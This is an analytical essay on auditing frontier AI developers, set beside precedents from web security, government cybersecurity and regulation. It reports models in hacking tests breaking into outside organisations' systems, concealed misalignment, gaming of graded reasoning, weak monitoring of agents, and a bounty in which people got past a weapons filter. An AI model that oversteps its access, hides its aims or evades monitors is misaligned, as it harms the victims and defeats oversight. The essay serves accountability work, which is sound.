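AI evaluators can have far more access to a model and the people who build it than a payment card assessor gets to a company's systems in a visit of a few weeks. Akinai (2026), a Japanese news article on METR's access to Anthropic, reports that since October a six-person METR team has had nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team has company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic can't veto publication of its risk analysis.

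AI companies also publish findings that make them look bad. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses several from Anthropic's August report. For instance, the company had trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and in one case had left unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. It had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading more than it should have, which weakens a safeguard because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to make it look good. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of such reports but came to value them for what they disclose.

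These disclosures are evidence against a simple version of the argument from precedent, which holds that companies show only what flatters them. But the company still chooses what to publish and how to explain it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the hacking incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better.

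### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The 186-page August report covers February to July 2026. One of its main claims is that misaligned models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in high-stakes settings, such as Anthropic's own research. Anthropic called this risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

Anthropic supports the claim with eight smaller ones. They include that its models probably aren't hiding strong abilities, that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about, affecting a model's behaviour generally, is "very unlikely". If a model did have such severe misalignment, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The overall risk therefore depends heavily on how unlikely that misalignment is. To use invented numbers, if the safeguards would work 60 percent of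 the time, a 2 percent chance of such misalignment leaves a 0.8 percent risk of catastrophe, while a 20 percent chance leaves an 8 percent risk, which few people would call low.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report because they had started before Anthropic granted METR wider access. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. The reviewers say they made small changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all their conclusions.

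Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training had made them trustworthy or its safeguards would have stopped them. That argument weakens with each improvement in ability unless better evidence about alignment or safeguards takes its place, and Anthropic released two newer versions of Mythos between July and the end of November.

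Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if one existed. As with a lax audit, readers learn little from the rating if a dangerous model would probably have received it too.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of all 186 public pages would therefore have been too reassured about the monitoring, and could have learned this only from someone who had seen the omitted examples.

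Withheld evidence mattered even more in METR's next assessment of the company, which covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a respectable reason, since a safety report that helped competitors move faster could itself do harm, but it would also cover a great deal of evidence that happened to be embarrassing. Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

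*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how the public and private versions differ. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called exceeding two overall "plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but a reader could have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

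### Does practice improve the audits?

A common argument for auditing AI companies now, before anyone knows how to do it well, is that companies and evaluators will learn by doing it. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports often enough to give some evidence of whether they do. The first review was *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. The table leaves out a review from March 2026.

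| Published | Risk reviewed | What METR saw | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Drafts of the report, including an unredacted one, and other material | Risk very low |
| May 2026 | Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research | The report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but the evidence presented was inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment in models up to July | The internal report only | Risk low, but the report couldn't rule out misalignment |
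| November 2026 | Automated research by models up to July | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but an early warning threshold may have been crossed |

METR's reasons are much more informative than its verdicts, because it agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk all four times. If METR had only issued pass/fail certificates, all four would have been passes, and a reader couldn't have told whether the models were safe or the evaluator was lenient.

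Anthropic's tests of research ability had mostly become too easy for its models, so its judgement rested largely on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR objected to the survey's small sample, wording and broad answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on that evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

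METR's access has clearly improved with practice. It is less clear whether the reports have improved, since reviewers found the evidence inadequate in May and again in October. The task may be getting harder faster than companies are getting better at it. METR had much more internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but still couldn't say for certain whether the July models had crossed Anthropic's own warning line.

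An organisation can have its security tested every year without learning from the results. *Security Mindset*, written by someone who had tested companies' defences for more than 20 years, describes an organisation that hired him annually to attack its website. Each year he reported the same flaw, which let an attacker insert malicious code into a web page. The organisation kept writing more complicated filters to block the particular attacks in his last report, and never made the simple change that would have fixed the cause. An AI company that trained its model on the exact questions an evaluator had used would be doing much the same thing, and its next score would look better.

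He doesn't think the repetition was a complete waste, though, because the software industry needed a long list of failed fixes before most people understood the right one. He worries that developers of advanced AI may not see many failures of each kind before one is fatal. That is a good reason to study small incidents closely, and to start before the audits work well.

Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that outside scientists can form their own views and other developers can copy what works. Outsiders could then also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra thinks METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face came fairly close to this, although it left out the prompts and the code. The November assessment of Anthropic, with most of its best evidence redacted,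 was much further away, even though METR had never had better access to the company.

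## How security claims became easier to check

Cotra asks evaluators to publish enough evidence for outsiders to form their own views, and web security offers a precedent. Companies that vouch for the identity of websites now record their work in public logs that anyone can search. They began doing this after one such company failed badly in 2011 despite holding a valid certificate from its auditor.

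### The collapse of DigiNotar

A browser that connects to a bank must check that it has reached the real bank. The bank's website proves this with a digital certificate, a file that ties a web address to an encryption key. (These are different from the certificates that auditors award to companies.) Firms called certificate authorities issue digital certificates, and each browser has a list of authorities it trusts. In 2011 any authority on the list could issue a certificate for almost any address, so a spy who wanted to impersonate Google could break into whichever authority had the weakest defences.

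DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. In November 2010 its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010), certified that DigiNotar's management system for issuing certificates met two European standards. The certification was valid for three years, with yearly audits. An intruder got into DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, about seven months after the certification.

*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by investigators from the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the attack on DigiNotar. The company kept its certificate-issuing servers in a highly secured room, on a part of its network that nobody could reach directly from the internet. But its firewall allowed many exceptions, and by July 1 the intruder had reached the servers through other machines. The intruder eventually controlled all eight servers and issued at least 531 false certificates.

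DigiNotar discovered the first of the fraudulent certificates on July 19, when staff repaired an automatic test that compared the certificates the company had issued with its office records. It revoked the ones it knew about, hired a security firm and thought it had contained the problem. It had missed a certificate for Google's websites, and somebody then used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, nearly all of them in Iran. The public found out on August 28, when a Gmail user posted a warning from the Chrome browser, which ran an extra check on Google's certificates. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20.

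PricewaterhouseCoopers may still have done its audit well, since an intruder can get past sound controls and controls can decay in seven months. The more basic problem was that Google had no way to see that DigiNotar had issued a certificate in its name. DigiNotar couldn't be sure what it had issued either, even when its logs contained no suspicious entries, because it kept them on the servers that the intruder controlled, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering.

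### A public record of certificates

Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers designed after the DigiNotar attack, makes false certificates visible. The project's website, Certificate Transparency, describes the process:

1. A website's owner asks an authority for a certificate, and the authority checks that the owner controls the address.
2. The authority prepares a preliminary version, which browsers will reject, and sends it to several public logs run by different organisations.
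3. Each log returns a signed receipt, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours.
4. The authority puts the receipts in the final certificate.
5. The visitor's browser looks for the receipts. Chrome and Safari require at least two.
6. Programs called monitors read the logs and alert owners when a new certificate names their address.

An attacker who breaks into a certificate authority must now put any fake certificate in the logs, where the owner of the web address can see it, or browsers that require logging will reject it.

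The way a log stores certificates prevents it from quietly deleting one. The log computes a short fingerprint of each certificate, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Deleting or changing any certificate would change that last fingerprint, which the log has already signed. Anyone can check that a certificate is in the log if the log supplies one fingerprint for each level of pairing, or about 30 for a log of a billion certificates.

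The logs soon revealed more than an authority's own investigation. In 2015 Google found that Symantec, a large authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. According to EFF, a digital rights group, this was the first discovery of its kind through Certificate Transparency. Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, writes that Google then found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. Its first report had covered less than 1 percent of the total. Google required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016, and Chrome later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

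*SoK* (2023), a survey of such systems, points out that the logs can't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. They help only if somebody reads them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address where the internet company Cloudflare runs a service that millions of devices use. All 12 were in the public logs. Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that it missed them, although it runs a log itself and sells alerts to other site owners. Its alerts didn't cover numerical addresses, and it had never turned them on for some of its other addresses because there were too many to review. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, and Fina said the certificates were for internal testing.

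Most site owners rely on somebody else's monitor, which raises the question of who checks the monitor. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) considers a corrupt monitor that sees a false certificate and deliberately ignores it. The paper proposes that monitors issue receipts, so that a site owner could later prove what the monitor had seen, but acknowledges that it is hard to ensure the receipts reach the right owner.

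AI companies could keep a similar log of models and tests. A company would enter a fingerprint of each model version, and a description of each safety test before running it. Readers could then tell whether the company had changed the model after testing it or published only some of the test results. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about how the model works. Cloud providers could enforce the log, as browsers do, by refusing to host a model that wasn't in it, though that wouldn't cover models a company uses only internally.

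Such a log would be less powerful than the one for websites. Google knew immediately that it hadn't requested Symantec's certificate, but a reader couldn't tell from the entry "tested for help with weapons, low risk" alone if it was false. The log would expose missing or altered tests, but bad tests would be hard to distinguish from good ones.

### Monthly grades at the State Department

A security certificate can quickly go out of date because office computers change daily. A 2002 law required US agencies to document and certify the security of their systems. The State Department spent $133 million over six years on 95,000 pages about some 150 systems, according to Nextgov's *Compliance focus is hampering cybersecurity, critics say* (2009). That is nearly $900,000 and more than 600 pages per system. John Streufert, the department's head of information security, told Nextgov that such reports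 were often extremely accurate but "out of date within days of being published". Senator Tom Carper said the reports would be worth the money if hackers' tactics were "as static as words typed on a piece of paper", according to testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2012).

In 2008 the department began scanning its machines automatically. Streufert (2010), in *Federal Information Security*, told Congress that software examined every computer and server on the network at least every 36 hours and checked their settings twice a month. Each flaw added points to an office's risk score, up to ten for the most dangerous, and the points came off when staff fixed it. The system reordered the list of most urgent repairs daily, and senior managers received a monthly grade from A+ to F.

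In the first year, the total score fell 89 percent at U.S. sites and nearly 90 percent abroad. Redmond Magazine's *Fight Over Windows Based Security Protocol* (2011) reports that Streufert also said the cost of certifying systems fell more than 60 percent. The department then planned to make each grade three times as hard to earn, so offices couldn't relax once they had an A.

These figures show that staff fixed the flaws the scanner could detect, but not that break-ins fell by 90 percent, because the department measured its success with the same score it had told everyone to lower. GAO's *Information Security* (2011) reports that the scores covered only Windows computers, leaving out equipment such as the network's roughly 5,000 routers and switches. The department couldn't show how far the points reflected the likelihood or impact of an attack on its own network, and some of the data was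 old or incomplete. But GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that the programme had improved security and motivated officials to make repairs.

The improvement didn't spread to the whole department. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023) counted 23,689 pieces of hardware that were no longer supported. Some operating systems had been out of support for more than 13 years, since about the time Streufert was describing the grades to Congress. Bureaus bought and ran much of their own equipment, and the chief information officer couldn't monitor all of it. A more recent GAO letter lists 95 recommendations that still need the officer's attention, though the department had dealt with hundreds in the previous year.

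Continuous measurement addresses the problem of audits going out of date, but people can still neglect whatever isn't measured. An AI company could run the same tests on every new version of a model and publish monthly figures on how many warnings its monitoring raised and how quickly staff reviewed them. The most useful figure would be the share of its AI agents' work that the monitoring covered. Without it, a company could report a falling number of incidents among the agents it monitors while leaving others unmonitored, as Anthropic's August report says it had done in one case.

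### Paying outsiders to find flaws

Automatic scanners mostly find flaws that somebody has already described. To find new ones, many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report a flaw privately. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner studied the bounties for the Chrome and Firefox browsers in 2013. Each programme had cost a little under $600,000 over three years, roughly the pay of one full-time security specialist in that time. Outsiders who earned bounties found about 28 percent of the flaws fixed in released versions of Chrome and 24 percent of those fixed in Firefox. They estimated that bounties were between 2 and 100 times as cost-effective as hiring specialists to look for flaws.

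The US Defense Department tried offering a bounty for security flaws in its public websites in 2016. About 1,400 people signed up and found 138 valid flaws. The bounty program cost $150,000, and the defence secretary, Ash Carter, said hiring a firm to do the same work would have cost more than $1 million.

These results show that outsiders find real flaws cheaply, but not how many flaws remained or how many attacks the repairs prevented. A company also chooses what outsiders may attack, and somebody has to read their reports. Cloudflare received two warnings about Fina's certificates through its own programme, on September 2 and 3, 2025, and staff misjudged both. The company acted only after a third report appeared on a public mailing list. Such mistakes may become more common, because AI makes plausible but worthless reports very easy to write. In early 2026 the curl project, which maintains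 a widely used free program for transferring data, ended its bounty after receiving too many such reports.

Bounties suit AI models fairly well. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past an experimental filter on questions about chemical weapons. More than 300 people took part, and four of them got answers to all eight forbidden questions. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total and published the results, including roughly how many hours the participants had spent, so readers could judge the effort behind the result. Feffer and colleagues had found that many reports on red teaming lacked this information. But a bounty works best when everyone can agree that an attack succeeded, and it would be much harder to write rules for a bounty on showing that a model has hidden aims.

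### Making companies admit to breaches

Companies that discover a breach would often prefer not to tell anyone. In 2002, California passed the first US law requiring companies to notify people whose data had leaked, and every other state eventually followed. Because the states acted in different years, researchers could compare those that had a law with those that didn't yet. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) did this with identity-theft complaints from 2002 to 2009 and estimated that the laws cut identity theft due to breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

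That effect is modest and uncertain. In an earlier version of the study, with data up to 2006, the estimate was just under 2 percent. The researchers also relied on complaints to the government, and many victims never complain or don't know how the thief got their details. The laws may also have helped researchers, a benefit the study didn't measure. Much of the research into which companies suffer breaches, including the hospital study by Angst and colleagues, would have been difficult without such disclosures.

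A notification law can't reveal a breach that the company hasn't noticed. PostQuantum's *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity’s Mistakes*, an article by a security consultant, makes this point about the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. In those incidents, models being tested for hacking ability got into other organisations' real systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
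| January | A Claude model gets into an outside system during a test, and nobody at Anthropic notices |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic will disclose in July |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reports an attack by an unidentified AI system |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its own models were responsible |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts to search its records and halts all its hacking tests |
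| July 24 | Anthropic has found three incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies the three organisations |
| July 30 | Anthropic tells the public |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident |

Willison (2026), a software developer, gives the order of the first two announcements. The later dates come from Anthropic, which also says it stopped the tests on the day it found records suggesting Claude might have reached the internet.

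Anthropic disclosed the incidents six days after finding them, which is quick. But it took about three months to notice the April incident and at least six to notice the January one, which Anthropic says its first search missed. A deadline for reporting known incidents, however short, would not have shortened those delays.

The victims didn't reliably notice either. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first announcement said they hadn't detected anything, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Hugging Face detected the attack on it but couldn't say whose model was behind it until OpenAI came forward.

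The best evidence for disclosure here is that OpenAI's announcement led to Anthropic's. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's own search. If OpenAI had settled the matter privately with Hugging Face, Anthropic might not have looked. Anthropic has since added monitoring that can step in while a test is running, which addresses the problem that a reporting rule applies only after an incident.

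### Penalties for false claims

If a company falsely claims to meet a standard, its own staff are the most likely to know. The False Claims Act, a US law from the Civil War, gives them a financial reason to report it. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for government money may have to pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties. An employee who reports the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually receives between 15 and 30 percent of the money recovered. In 2021 the Justice Department began using the act systematically against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity.

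Several of these cases concerned a score that defence contractors had to calculate for themselves. A company starts with 110 points, one for each requirement in a NIST standard, and loses one, three or five points for each requirement it doesn't meet. The lowest possible score is −203.

MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the true score was −142. The company corrected the official record only in June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle the case. Georgia Tech's research arm paid $875,000 the same year to settle a case without admitting liability. The government alleged that the university had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide computer system that didn't exist, and that a defence research laboratory had gone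 without antivirus software for years.

The act gives companies less reason to lie, because employees who might share in the settlement make discovery more likely and triple damages make it more expensive. Suppose an honest score would cost a company contracts worth $500,000 in profit, and a lie would cost it $4.6 million if discovered. An 11 percent chance of discovery is then enough to make lying lose money on average.

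The act covers only claims connected with government money, and it punishes dishonesty rather than weak security. A contractor that admits to a score of −142 may lose work, but it hasn't broken this law. Penalties like these also give lawyers a reason to make claims vaguer. If AI companies' safety claims are already as vague as Cotra thinks, no court could find them false.

### From self-assessment to outside certification

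The Defense Department decided it couldn't rely on contractors' own scores. Its new programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), began to appear in contracts in November 2025. Contractors that hold only basic contract information still assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Many of those with more sensitive information will need an outside assessor to check all 110 requirements every three years, a stage that is scheduled to start on November 10, 2026. Government assessors examine the companies with the most sensitive work. The department estimated that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need a certificate from an outside assessor.

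An outside assessor would have had a good chance of noticing the difference between 104 and −142. But the contractor still chooses and pays the assessor, as in the card industry. The certificate covers only the systems that handle the protected information, and three years is a long time between examinations. A contractor can get a conditional certificate with 88 points if its remaining problems are among the less serious ones, but it must fix them within 180 days.

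The programme partly makes up for these weaknesses by backing the audit with the threat of a lawsuit. Every year, a senior official at each company must affirm that the company still complies, and a false affirmation could lead to a case under the False Claims Act. It's too early to know whether certified contractors suffer fewer breaches.

### Legal duties for AI companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the nearest AI equivalent to these laws. Its strictest rules cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

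- publish a safety framework and follow it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks;
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

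The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Each violation can cost the company up to $1 million.

SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's voluntary policy. That is an improvement on a policy the company can ignore, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. The law doesn't require an outside audit, and its definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The July incidents injured nobody, so SB 53 probably didn't require either company to report them.

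Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models, including with adversarial attacks, and to reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving the Commission misleading information. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, which equals the maximum fines for 1,500 violations of SB 53.

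A voluntary code of practice explains how a developer can comply. Developers that sign it should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. As in California, the reporting period starts only when the developer learns of the incident. The code mentions cyberattacks specifically, so it seems closer to covering incidents like those in July than California's law does. Developers should also use outside evaluators in many cases, but they normally select the evaluators themselves.

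### RAND's four models

These laws are two of a wide range of approaches. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compares four ways to make AI developers protect their models from theft and tampering. Its ratings are judgements based on seven existing security regimes, interviews and earlier literature.

| Approach | Who checks | Strongest sanction | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
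|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards, set by law | Government inspectors, who also try to break in | Suspension of operations | High | High | High |
| Approval to sell to the federal government | Outside assessor | Loss of approval | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Outside assessor | Loss of certificate | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Mostly the companies themselves | None | Low | Low | Low |

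Only the first approach would cover every high-risk developer, whether or not it wanted to take part. It would also address the problem of the paid assessor, because government inspectors don't depend on the developer for their next contract. But the government would need inspectors who understand frontier AI, and AI companies pay such people very well. A law passed now could also lock in requirements that soon become outdated, as the Orange Book's did.

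Federal approval depends on developers wanting government business, so overly strict requirements might drive them away. Industry certification most resembles the card companies' system, and Mitch and colleagues expect its standards to be fairly lenient for the same reason. They add that companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them. The fourth approach could still do some good, for example by giving developers access to the government's penetration testers. The White House accord falls between the last two approaches, since it is voluntary but promises outside auditors.

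RAND's researchers think the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous frontier AI might become. Somebody who thinks a catastrophe is possible has reason to accept the burden of the first approach. All four approaches are about keeping models secure, however. A developer could protect a model perfectly from theft and still release one that behaves dangerously.

### Audits with grades

Someone who hears that a company "passed an outside audit" doesn't know whether the auditor spent three weeks asking a model questions or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that every audit of a leading AI company state one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

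| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system from outside, plus a few internal documents | Possible already |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | The system with its safeguards removed, internal records, staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Every model, system and decision, with constant monitoring | Early 2027 at best |
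| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware tests and surprise inspections | Late 2027 at best |

The proposal is unusually explicit about what each level would miss. An auditor at AAL-1 should notice dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but can't detect deliberate concealment because they mostly accept the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and can catch carelessness or selective publication of favourable results, but could still miss a secret training run or a sophisticated fraud. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment, and AAL-4 is for readers who suspect that the company is actively trying to deceive them.

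Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They acknowledge that work at AAL-1, the lowest level, wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries. Their proposal covers the whole company, including models used only internally. A finding would lapse automatically when one of its main assumptions stopped being true, which would deal with the problem of Heartland's certificate, which gave customers no sign that anything might have changed since April.

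Grades would have helped readers distinguish METR's two reviews of Anthropic. METR saw far more of the company's data for its November 2026 assessment than for its October review, but a casual reader would know only that METR had reviewed the company twice.

The grades don't change who pays for audits. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to fund them, and for a body to inspect the auditors, like the one that oversees US accounting firms. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and rules to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Several of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, though the paper also lists in detail what each level would miss, which does little to promote audits.

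The Orange Book also had grades, and most manufacturers stopped at C2, near the bottom, because buyers asked for nothing higher. AI companies could likewise stop at AAL-1 if customers and governments treat it as a pass. A company that meant to deceive its auditor could then easily get the same certificate as everyone else.
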